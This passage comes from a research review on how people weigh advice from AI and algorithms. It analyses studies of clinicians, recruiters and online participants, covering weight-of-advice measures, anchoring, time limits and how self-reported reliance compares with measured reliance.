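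Experienced radiologists ignored correct advice more often than novices did, and never based their first opinion on the AI's verdict. But wrong advice still seemed to affect them. They were right for 83% of patients without the AI and 67% with wrong advice, a difference of two people out of 12. They more often looked for a diagnosis that fit both their own opinion and the AI's instead of giving up their own. Among the intensive-care clinicians, by contrast, seniority did not seem to predict how people used the advice, and both members of the Trust group were senior physicians.

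### Why recruiters prefer an overall impression to a rule

The physicians in these studies saw an AI's advice before deciding, but many people who hire staff don't get advice from an algorithm at all. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, surveyed 323 people involved in hiring and ran two focus groups with 21 professionals, mostly psychologists. They asked whether people combine test scores, interview ratings and other information in their heads or with a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores. Research has repeatedly found that fixed rules predict performance better.

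In the first survey, of 93 mostly German respondents, 87% said they most often relied on an overall impression. In the second, of 230 mostly American respondents, 82% did. Many formed this impression in a team discussion. Some also used a rule, typically rejecting candidates below a cut-off score and then choosing among the rest by judgement. They used the rule for clear cases and their own judgement for difficult ones, which is nearly the reverse of consulting an algorithm only when unsure.

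Respondents gave several reasons for not always using an algorithm. In the German survey, 35% could not or did not want to turn all their information into numbers, 30% had no algorithm available, and 24% said that colleagues, managers or others would not accept one. About a fifth believed that combining an algorithm with their own judgement gave the best decisions. In the American survey, 23% felt that an algorithm would reduce their autonomy, and 23% felt that it would lower their status. Only 3% of the German respondents mentioned status.

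The 87% and 82% don't show how often recruiters would reject an algorithm's recommendation, because a recruiter without an algorithm has no recommendation to reject. It is also doubtful that all respondents understood the question. After reading an explanation of the two methods, they had to say which one each of three examples used, or that it was impossible to tell. In the American survey, 7% got all three right and 70% got at least one right. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 4% and 70%. In the German survey, 43% got all three right, so those answers deserve more weight.

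The focus groups described a use for algorithms that the surveys had not covered. Several participants liked the idea of a rule based on published research as an "anchor" they could depart from. This is anchoring in the sense used here, except that they would have to explain each correction. They valued it mainly because it would make them aware of how they were weighing the information. Others objected that each case was too individual for a rule, and that psychologists are stubborn and trust their gut feeling.

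### Responsibility and everyday use

Professionals have to answer for their decisions, so they may have reasons to accept or reject advice that are unrelated to its accuracy. In interviews reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians who treat medical emergencies wanted clear recommendations but worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with one, especially if the recommendation was saved in the patient's record. A doctor with this worry might follow advice she doubts. In Lehner and Yeo's model, the risk lay in following the advice, because reviewers blamed clinicians who deferred to an AI that was wrong. Recruiters who expect colleagues to object to an algorithm are under similar pressure not to use one. Accountability can therefore push people towards the advice or away from it, depending on which mistake others are more likely to notice.

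Using an AI can also make people more careful. One physician in the 2026 sepsis experiment spent longer on each patient because the AI felt like someone looking over their shoulder and judging the decision.

In everyday work, people also decide whether to see the advice at all. A dermatologist interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described a tool that compares photographs of a patient's skin over time and circles every small change. It circled so many that the dermatologist's team turned the AI off and compared the images themselves. Turning the AI off is a way of ignoring its advice, but a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not record it as a rejection.

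Figures on how often professionals use a tool don't show how much it affects their decisions. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* surveyed 131 practitioners in England's public talking-therapy services who already worked with an AI tool. Of these, 59% said it supported the majority of their assessments. But a practitioner could have the tool's information for every client and barely read it, or use it to confirm what she already thought.

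Interviews about how people would use a tool need similar caution. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 11 of 20 professionals said they would be comfortable trusting an AI that suggested a familiar treatment in line with usual practice. Such advice would seldom change what they did, so they could trust it while hardly relying on it. Sixteen of the 20 said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision. Yet one general practitioner said he wouldn't double-check the AI's output, because he assumed it had been properly approved and thought checking would defeat the purpose of having it. A clinician who works this way is following the AI, even though he formally has the final say.

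## What recorded decisions show about the strategies

Researchers who record a person's first estimate, the advice and the final estimate don't have to rely on the person's own account of how they used the advice. But they often summarise these records as a mean weight of advice, which can hide different strategies.

Those differences affect accuracy. In the earlier example, a person's errors have an SD of 12, and the model advising her has errors with an SD of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 with hers. If she moves 30% of the way to the advice every time, her expected squared error is about 90. If she adopts the advice in a random 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest, her mean weight on the advice is still 30%, but her expected squared error is about 131, not much better than the 144 she would get alone.

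In Soll and Larrick's experiments on advice between people, participants chose either their own estimate or the adviser's more often than they averaged the two. This suggests that people often alternate between ignoring advice and adopting it.

### Whether to use the advice, and how far to move

A two-step model describes each decision by the probability that the person uses the advice at all and how far they move toward it if they do. The mean weight of advice is the product of the two.

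| How often she uses the advice | How far she moves when she uses it | Mean weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | All the way | 0.3 |
| 60% of cases | Halfway | 0.3 |
| Every case | 30% of the way | 0.3 |

In a fuller version, a person can decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. If she declines in 50% of cases, adopts in 10% and moves halfway in 40%, her mean weight is again 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers fit such a model by estimating the probability of each outcome and, separately, the size of the compromises. This lets them find causes that affect only one step. For example, confidence might determine whether a person uses the advice but not how far she then moves.

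In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) used a two-step model to compare advice from people and from AI. In their main experiments, 436 Americans each did one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online post, or whether someone earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw the advice as a position on the same slider, and answered again. Some read that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people, but everyone's advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts.

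The researchers counted a person as having used the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

| Task | Answers changed when the advice was labelled "human" | Answers changed when it was labelled "AI" | Which participants thought was better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

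On every task, people changed their answers more often when the advice seemed to come from the source they thought was better. When they changed an answer, the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the label affects whether people use advice but has little effect on how they use it. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people behaved alike under both labels, and the researchers' strict threshold made a significant result less likely.

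Participants' confidence in their first answer had a larger effect on whether they changed it than their beliefs about the source of the advice did. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the odds of changing the answer were about 44% lower. This is consistent with people using advice mostly when they are unsure. Everyone saw the advice, so the result doesn't show whether confidence affects the decision to look at it.

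The results for the second step are harder to interpret. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that people made larger changes when the advice agreed with their first answer. But they scored a change as positive if it made the person surer of that answer and negative if less sure. Advice that agrees will therefore tend to produce positive scores, and advice that disagrees will tend to produce negative ones, even if both move people equally far. The difference mainly shows that people moved towards the advice.

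The effect of beliefs about the source was also inconsistent across experiments. In the main experiments, participants read that the advice was 80% accurate. When the researchers repeated the paintings task and described the same advice as 65% accurate, the effect disappeared, and when they described it as 95% accurate, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a patient's skin lesion. The advice came from a real model that was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists changed about 30% of their answers whichever label they saw, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%. Those with more years of practice were less likely to change an answer, but when they did, experience had no clear effect on the size of the change. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

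All these percentages are shares of answers rather than of people, so they don't show how much individuals differed. The statistical model allowed for differences in how inclined people were to change their answers, but the published results describe what made changes more or less common on average.

### Estimates that change without any advice

Some participants might have changed their answers even without advice, because they had a second chance to think. None of these experiments included a group that answered twice without advice, but *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) did. In that study, 643 online participants estimated the prices of 30 apartments, taken from the New York data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used, and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways.

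| What participants saw in the review | Reviewed estimates they changed | Average change per reviewed estimate (dollars) | Average gain in accuracy over all 30 apartments (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each apartment again | 29% | 65,000 | No clear gain |
| Each apartment with a model's price | 67% | 179,000 | 105,000 |
| Random pairs of apartments | 44% | 118,000 | No clear gain |
| Pairs they had ranked differently from most people | 69% | 206,000 | 33,000 |
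| The same kind of pairs, with a note about the difference | 74% | 196,000 | 28,000 |

People who saw each apartment again without the model's price changed 29% of their estimates. Without this group, researchers might have credited the model with all the changes in the second row, where people changed 67% of their estimates. If everyone who would have changed an estimate without the model's price also changed it after seeing the price, then the price caused changes to 38% of the estimates (67% minus 29%). That is a little over half of the 71% that would otherwise have stayed the same.

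When people changed an estimate, they changed it by about 226,000 dollars on average without advice and 266,000 with it (the average change across all estimates divided by the share changed). Seeing the model's price more than doubled how often people changed their estimates but increased the size of each change by only about a fifth. The advice affected the direction of the changes more than their size, since the changes people made without it did not clearly improve accuracy.

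The fourth row is the best evidence in these records for checking again. A model chose which pairs to show, but participants saw no recommended price and no explanation of why they were seeing those pairs. They still changed 69% of the estimates they reviewed, about as many as people who saw a price. Their accuracy improved less, partly because they reviewed only some of their 30 estimates.

People who saw the model's price probably checked less. They finished the review faster than the first round of estimates, whereas the people in the fourth row took longer. This is only weak evidence, because people are likely to be quicker the second time they see an apartment, and those who saw each apartment again without advice were also faster.

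### Weights of advice on different tasks

The mean weight people give to advice varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) cites several means from earlier research, then reports a new study of general practitioners (GPs).

| Task | Advisor | Mean weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many cattle had a disease | People | Mostly 0.2 to 0.3 |
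| General knowledge | People with poor answers | 0.26 |
| General knowledge | People with good answers | 0.52 |
| Judging images and making forecasts | Algorithm | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| The same kinds of task, done by national security professionals | Algorithm | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Business forecasting | Statistical model | 0.28 |
| Choosing drug doses for imaginary patients, done by students | Algorithm | 0.25 |

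In one study, GPs read descriptions of imaginary patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer and estimated each patient's risk. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator built into the software that British GPs use, and could revise their own. On average, they gave the calculator's estimate and their own about equal weight.

The security professionals in the table gave algorithms little weight and the GPs gave them a lot, so the table doesn't show that experts generally resist algorithms. The GPs were working within their own field with a calculator based on the records of 2.5 million patients, while some of the security professionals' tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. Since the task, the people and the quality of the advice all vary between studies, comparing their averages can't show which one matters.

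Pálfi and colleagues also asked whether GPs moved less when the calculator's estimate was far from their own. The weight of advice often falls with distance, and researchers have two explanations. People may reject advice that seems extreme, or they may move further as the distance grows, but at a slower rate. Both explanations predict a falling weight, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at how far people move. The made-up figures below show the difference.

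| Distance from first estimate to advice | Movement if people reject extreme advice | Movement if the pull grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (weight 0.5) | 5 (weight 0.5) |
| 40 | 16 (weight 0.4) | 16 (weight 0.4) |
| 100 | 10 (weight 0.1) | 30 (weight 0.3) |

When advice is surprising, a person in the second column ignores much of it, while a person in the third still compromises. The calculator's influence on GPs did not fall substantially when its advice conflicted with their judgement, which counts against the idea that they typically dismissed surprising advice. The average doesn't show how many GPs compromised, but the individual records should if each GP assessed most of the 23 patient descriptions the researchers wrote.

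In the judgement-first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in weight of advice between a simple model with visible workings and a complex one with hidden workings. This suggests that transparency didn't increase reliance on the model overall, but it could have led some people to adopt the model's price and others to reject it. Each person priced twelve apartments, so researchers could check for this by comparing the spread of individual weights as well as the means.

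The way researchers average the same decisions can also change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) report a game in which 69 people on a university course played city managers. In each round, they forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw advice and forecast again. The researchers had set all the numbers beforehand, but told players that the advice came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

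| Apparent source of the advice | Weight when all rounds are pooled | Average of each person's mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| The city's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI has the highest weight in one column and the lowest in the other. The pooled method finds the single weight that best predicts all the final forecasts, so each round counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. Suppose someone moves their forecast 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away in one round, and 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away in another. The weights are 0.2 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.45, but the pooled weight is about 0.70 because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

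The higher pooled weights therefore suggest that participants gave more weight to advice that was far from their forecast, the opposite of what Yaniv found. Alternatively, the people whose first forecasts were furthest off may have relied most on advice. Neither column supports a ranking of the three sources, because the pooled weights are very uncertain (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI) and the differences in the other column are not significant. The sources also appeared in a fixed order and with different tasks.

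In rounds where both AIs gave advice, the pooled weights were 0.35 on the person's own forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Weights like these could come from participants who each blended the three numbers almost equally, or from a group in which a third of people used each number alone. Liu and Sinchaisri did not estimate weights for individuals, because each participant had only two rounds with each arrangement of advice.

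### More time to disagree with a wrong answer

Researchers have also used recorded decisions to study anchoring, by varying how long people have to move away from the advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the time experiment that Collins criticised. Forty-seven online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, and they could see an AI's prediction from the start. They had practised on 15 students, for whom the AI was right 85% of the time, and the researchers had told them to expect that accuracy.

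In the test, the AI was right for 21 of the 36 students. For eight of the other 15, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants judged the students in blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student depending on the block. They disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second increased disagreement with these predictions by an estimated one percentage point, but because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, the increase could plausibly have been as small as 0.1 points or as large as 1.8.

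People disagreed with the AI about the other 28 students around 10% of the time at every time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. They seem to have used it to find evidence in the clear cases. The AI was also wrong about seven of these 28 students, and extra time seems to have done little to help people notice these errors.

Rastogi and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring. A simpler explanation is that people read a student's details more accurately when they have more time. Ruling this out would have required a group working without the AI under the same time limits. If that group's accuracy also rose by 19 points between 10 and 25 seconds, anchoring would not be needed to explain the result.

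The second experiment, with 479 participants, did include a group without the AI, though only with 25 seconds per student. The AI was right for 60% of the 40 students and had low confidence in half of its predictions. The results below are for the low-confidence predictions that were wrong.

| Group | Time for these students | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
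| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, and participants saw whether its confidence was low or high | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Comparing the first and fourth rows, where people had equal time, measures how much they relied on the AI. Participants would have disagreed with its wrong answer 61.8% of the time without the AI, and disagreed 37.5% of the time with it. Seeing the AI's answer therefore eliminated about 39% of the disagreements, compared with 29% when people could see that its confidence was low.

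Seven more seconds alone added only 1.1 percentage points (fourth row versus second), far less than the roughly 7 points expected from the first experiment. The first experiment may have overstated the effect of time, or the reversed predictions may have been unusually easy to spot. Shorter limits did not reliably increase agreement either. When the AI was confident, people who had 10 seconds and no information about its confidence agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for those who had about 18 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the first group had come to distrust the AI because they got long time limits only when it was likely to be wrong.

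Telling people how confident the AI was seems to have helped more than giving them extra time. That fits a strategy of following the AI when it is confident and thinking for oneself when it isn't. But every group that saw the AI's confidence also had the adjusted time limits, so the information might not have helped without the extra time.

### Inferring a strategy from final answers

In an advice-first study, researchers have to infer what a person would have answered alone. Rastogi and colleagues give a formula that shows what such an inference involves. It treats a person's final belief, expressed as odds, as a product of three parts:

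$$\text{final odds} = (\text{odds from the evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{odds from the advice})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

If all three exponents are 1, the person combines the information according to the ordinary rules of probability. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much weight the person gives the advice. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0 ignores it, and someone with a very large $\beta$ follows it. In this model, a $\beta$ above 1 means anchoring bias.

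Suppose a student's details favour "pass" by 3 to 1, the AI predicts "fail", and both outcomes are equally common. A participant who believes that the AI is right 85% of the time treats its prediction as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of "fail". With a $\beta$ of 1, she ends up at about 1.9 to 1 for "fail" and agrees with the AI. Another participant believes that the AI is right only 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, but she has a $\beta$ of about 4.3 and ends up at the same 1.9 to 1. She is badly biased, yet she gives the same answer as the first participant, who is reasoning correctly from what the researchers told her. To estimate $\beta$, researchers therefore also need to know how accurate each person thinks the AI is. Rastogi and colleagues use the formula to argue that more agreement with the AI means stronger anchoring, which holds only if beliefs about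 the AI's accuracy stay the same.

The odds from the evidence are hidden too, because nobody asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Researchers can estimate these odds if participants also judge some cases without the AI. They use a statistical model to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty from those answers, and to predict what each person would probably have answered alone in the cases where they had advice. They then compare possible rules for using the advice and find the one that makes the person's actual answers most likely.

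To see how this can work, suppose a group of people get wrong advice on an equal number of easy and hard yes-or-no cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Right with wrong advice, if people follow it in a random 30% of cases | 63% | 42% | 52.5% |
| Right with wrong advice, if people use it mostly when unsure | 85% | 20% | 52.5% |

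The two strategies give the same overall accuracy, but their results differ when easy and hard cases are separated. In the last row, the advice replaces about 6% of the correct answers on easy cases and 67% on hard ones.

This inference depends on the person feeling less sure about cases she is more likely to get wrong, because the model has no ratings of her confidence in her unaided judgement for the advised cases. If she is often confident and wrong, as some of the Stall Catchers players may have been, she will keep her answer on hard cases. The model will then classify her as rejecting advice when unsure, although she never felt unsure. The inference also depends on her reading a case the same way whether or not advice is on the screen. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt this, since people who had first priced the apartments alone seemed more likely to notice an odd layout.

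Researchers can check the method by simulating people who use known strategies and seeing whether the model identifies those strategies. A harder test is to run the same task in a judgement-first design and compare the inferred adoption rates with the observed switch rates. If the rates match, the assumptions are probably reasonable for that task. If they don't, the model may be wrong, or people may have used the advice differently because they had already committed to an answer.

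The method also needs many decisions from each person to identify that person's strategy with much confidence. With only a few, researchers can still estimate how common each strategy is in the group.

### Records of when people ask for advice

When people have to ask for advice, researchers can observe part of the strategy of consulting it only when unsure. In ten rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants saw the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code within a time limit. When the code had four characters, they got the forecast in 50.7% of rounds. The researchers compared this with what would happen if everyone had the same chance of getting the forecast in each of the two rounds.

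| Rounds in which a participant obtained the advice | Participants | Expected if everyone had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28 | 17 |
| One | 12 | 34 |
| Both | 29 | 18 |

The average of about half describes only the 12 people in the middle row. Most participants obtained the advice both times or neither time. People who consult an AI only when unsure would often differ between rounds, so these figures suggest that this strategy was less common here than a general habit of looking or not looking. Two rounds are too few to be sure, since someone who felt unsure both times would also have looked twice. Over all ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and only three always did, so most people's behaviour varied. Comparing each person's requests with their confidence in their first forecasts would show whether they asked when they were unsure.

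Some people who appeared not to use the advice had tried to get it. When this required entering a ten-character code, participants tried in about 42% of rounds, whether they had ten seconds or eight. But 41 of 59 attempts succeeded with ten seconds, compared with 27 of 58 with eight. A record of only the advice they received would therefore show a sharp drop in use, even though they tried to get it about as often.

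Logs of everyday chatbot use have the same weakness and also lack the person's first forecast. If a manager asks a chatbot how many grant applications to expect and it answers 400, the log doesn't show whether she already had 390 in mind and wanted to check it, had 250 in mind and changed her plans, or had no idea and copied the answer. She may also have planned for 250 anyway, since the final decision usually happens outside the conversation. Her later messages might help, for example if she objects that last year's figure was much lower. But people who accept or reject an answer without saying so can leave identical logs, and those who decide without asking leave none. Such records can show how often people ask for advice and what they ask about, but researchers can't calculate a switch rate or a weight of advice unless they also collect people's own judgements before the chatbot answers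 and their decisions afterwards.

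## How closely reports match measured reliance

To check what people say about how they used advice, researchers need to know what the same people did. Few studies collect both, and most that do ask how much people trust the advisor or which advisor they prefer, instead of how they used the advice.

### Using an AI without mentioning it

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 online participants each judge 50 people from short descriptions. Half of the participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people had a high income. On each task, one group of 50 participants worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. All participants learned the right answer after each decision, and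 at the end they commented on the strategies they had used.

| What people described using | No AI | AI prediction | AI prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the AI | – | 7 | 9 |
| The data and the AI | – | 14 | 25 |
| Mainly the data | 74 | 46 | 34 |
| Gut feeling, alone or with the data | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Blank or nonsense answer | 19 | 25 | 25 |

Of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions, 80 described using the data without mentioning the AI, 39 described using both, and only 16 said they mainly used the AI. People with the AI were more accurate than people without it on the income task, but there was no clear difference on the reoffending task. People who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as people who gave a strategy without mentioning it. Alufaisan and colleagues contrast the limited use people reported with the clear benefit of having the AI, which suggests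 that some people used it without saying so.

Two of their supporting results are weaker than they look. The first is that participants were more accurate when the AI was more accurate on the 50 cases they received. But the cases an AI gets right may also be easier for people, so someone who ignored the AI might also do better on those sets. The researchers left participants without AI out of this analysis because those participants saw no predictions. Including them would have been a useful check, because if their accuracy also rose with the accuracy the AI would have had on their cases, the pattern would be little evidence that people used the AI.

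Participants also agreed with the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but people who ignore an AI will do this too. For example, someone who is right on 65% of cases on her own, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, will match 65% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones.

The benefit on the income task is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Someone must have used the AI, but only 25 of the 100 people who saw its income predictions mentioned it. If it raised the average accuracy of all 100 by 5 percentage points, for example, and those 25 people produced the whole gain, they would have improved by an average of 20 points and been much more accurate than everyone else. The comparison by strategy showed no such difference, but it could have missed a real one on the income task because it combined the two tasks, and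 30 of the 55 people who mentioned the AI were predicting reoffending, where it helped little.

The 50 people whose answers could not be coded probably did not produce the gain either. Their accuracy was close to guessing, while the AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending, so anyone who regularly followed it would have done better. Excluding these people raises the share who mentioned the AI from 28% of all 200 participants to 37% of the 150 with usable answers.

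Some people probably used the AI without mentioning it, though nobody can tell how many. Leaving it out is also different from denying its influence. The researchers asked for comments on strategy in general, and a person who read every description carefully and glanced at the prediction might mention only the reading. People who saw an explanation mentioned the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (34 against 21), but they did not follow it more often. The explanation may have made the AI more noticeable, and so easier to recall when people described what they had done.

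Accuracy measures reliance only indirectly, so a better test would compare people's answers. For each income case, researchers could calculate how often people without AI gave the answer the AI predicted, then check whether people who described using only the data gave that answer more often. Inkpen and colleagues' analysis has the same problem when it links written strategies to improvement.

### Trust ratings and accepted advice

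In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared trust with behaviour in a fact-checking task. They asked 208 online participants to imagine having to release assessments of whether claims were true, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two documents the AI had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, then ticked the kinds of information they had based their choice on. After the last claim, they answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

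People who trusted the AI more accepted its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in acceptance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with above-average trust would accept an above-average number of verdicts, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later thesis, reprints this result but calls the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". That name is misleading because the questionnaire did not ask people how they had used the verdicts.

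The exact size of the correlation is uncertain. Warren and colleagues also report it separately for the study's three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and those correlations are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations could produce a positive one overall only if the groups differed greatly in trust and acceptance, and they did not. The minus signs may be a mistake, or the researchers may have scored one measure in reverse. Even without the signs, the three figures average only 0.29, and combining similar groups should not raise that to the overall figure of 0.425. If the group figures are the right size, trust accounted for 3% to 12% of the differences in acceptance.

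However, measuring only eight decisions per person makes reports look less accurate than they are. Suppose people's true acceptance rates differ with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 percentage points. At the rates in this study, chance alone would make a rate based on eight decisions vary with an SD of about 16 points. Even if everyone reported their general tendency perfectly, their reports would correlate at only about 0.7 with the observed rates.

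People also rated their trust after making the decisions. Someone who had accepted seven of the AI's verdicts might infer that she trusted it, so the correlation doesn't show that trust led people to accept its advice.

The options people ticked after each claim are closer to a report of strategy. The comparison below uses the three groups. One group saw a reason for the AI's certainty, one saw a reason for its verdict, and one saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

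| | Reason for certainty | Reason for verdict | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions people said they based on the documents | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Decisions people said they based on the AI's explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| Decisions people said they based on the AI's verdict | 40% | 46% | 38% |
| Decisions in which people used the AI's verdict | 52% | 58% | 54% |

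The people who got no reason opened far more of the documents than the other groups, but said they had used them about as often as the other groups did. Both can be true, since a person can open two documents and find them useless, or base her decision on only one. A tick for "evidence" is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence someone looked at. The people without a reason also said they had used the AI's explanation in 34% of decisions, although their "explanation" contained only the verdict and the certainty score. They may have meant that they used the verdict or the score, though the form had separate boxes for those.

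Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict in 54.6% of decisions and ticked it as a basis in 41.1%, so in at least 13% of decisions they accepted the verdict without naming it as a reason. Many of them may have read the documents, reached the same conclusion and accepted the verdict because it was right. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so researchers can't distinguish these people from those who relied on the verdict but credited the documents.

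The first version of the task asked whether each claim was true. In practice sessions, people who thought aloud often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question to whether to use its prediction. This made people pay more attention to the AI, but it also changed what the behaviour measures, because choosing "do more research" could mean that the AI seemed wrong or only that the person wanted more information.

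### Following an assistant that people rate as unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of them with a chatbot and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, they had it always argue against the student's first answer, so the share of students who ended up agreeing with it is the share who switched answers.

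Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched in the fifth, with feedback | Rating, with feedback | Switched in the fifth, no feedback | Rating, no feedback |
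|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 | 88% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 89% | 3.9 |

With feedback, the ratings and the switch rates ranked the three chatbots in the same order. But 61% of the students who gave one chatbot an average rating of 2.5 had just switched to its answer after it had been wrong four times in a row, which would be hard to guess from the rating alone.

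Part of that 61% is probably chance. The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of about 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched without the chatbot, so it accounts for about 21 percentage points. Their estimate assumes that a student with no confidence at all is equally likely to give either answer the second time. If people tend to repeat their first answer even when guessing, fewer would have switched without the chatbot, and its effect was larger. A group that answered twice without a conversation would show how many students switch on their own.

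The timing of the ratings may also explain some of the gap. Students rated the chatbot after learning the right answer to the fifth question, on which it had given about half of them wrong advice. A student could have thought fairly well of the chatbot when she switched, then rated it low after learning that its advice had been wrong again.

She could also have thought the chatbot unreliable and still switched because she had no idea of the answer. In the fourth conversation, about a question that students had felt sure of, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. Students seem to have loosely followed a rule of using advice only when unsure, but that was a poor way to use this chatbot. If an advisor has always been wrong on two-choice questions, its record is a reason to choose the opposite of what it recommends.

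Without feedback, switch rates were almost identical whatever the chatbot's record, but students said the chatbot that had always been right made fewer errors than the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been vaguely aware of the difference without acting on it, or that their earlier behaviour shaped their ratings. The second explanation has some support, since students who disagreed with the chatbot in the first four conversations adopted its answer 83% of the time when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. Ratings given at the end may reflect all five conversations, while the switch rate describes only the last.

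In a third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with high confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Only 21% of students switched if they had feedback and their chatbot had always been wrong before, compared with 48% of students without feedback. The switch rate for the same kind of advisor can therefore range from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths. A single rating of the advisor can't predict how often people will switch, because that also depends on how sure they were at first and what they learned about its errors.

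Reported and measured reliance matched better in the fourth experiment, which compared a chatbot with human advisors and gave everyone feedback. People rated the chatbot as more reliable and ended up agreeing with it in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisors. A good record raised the chatbot's rating and how often people had switched to its answer by the end, but had no clear effect on either measure for human advisors. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who switched were the ones who gave the higher ratings.

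### Preferring an advisor and using its advice

People can also state a clear preference for one source of advice without being more persuaded by it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events, showed them advice and let them revise their forecasts. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second of two studies, they preferred advice that combined both sources. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them.

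The same seems to happen among professionals. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes research in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, though the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that people changed their answers about six percentage points more often when the advice seemed to come from the source they thought was better at the task. So a preference may affect behaviour, but too little for many studies to detect.

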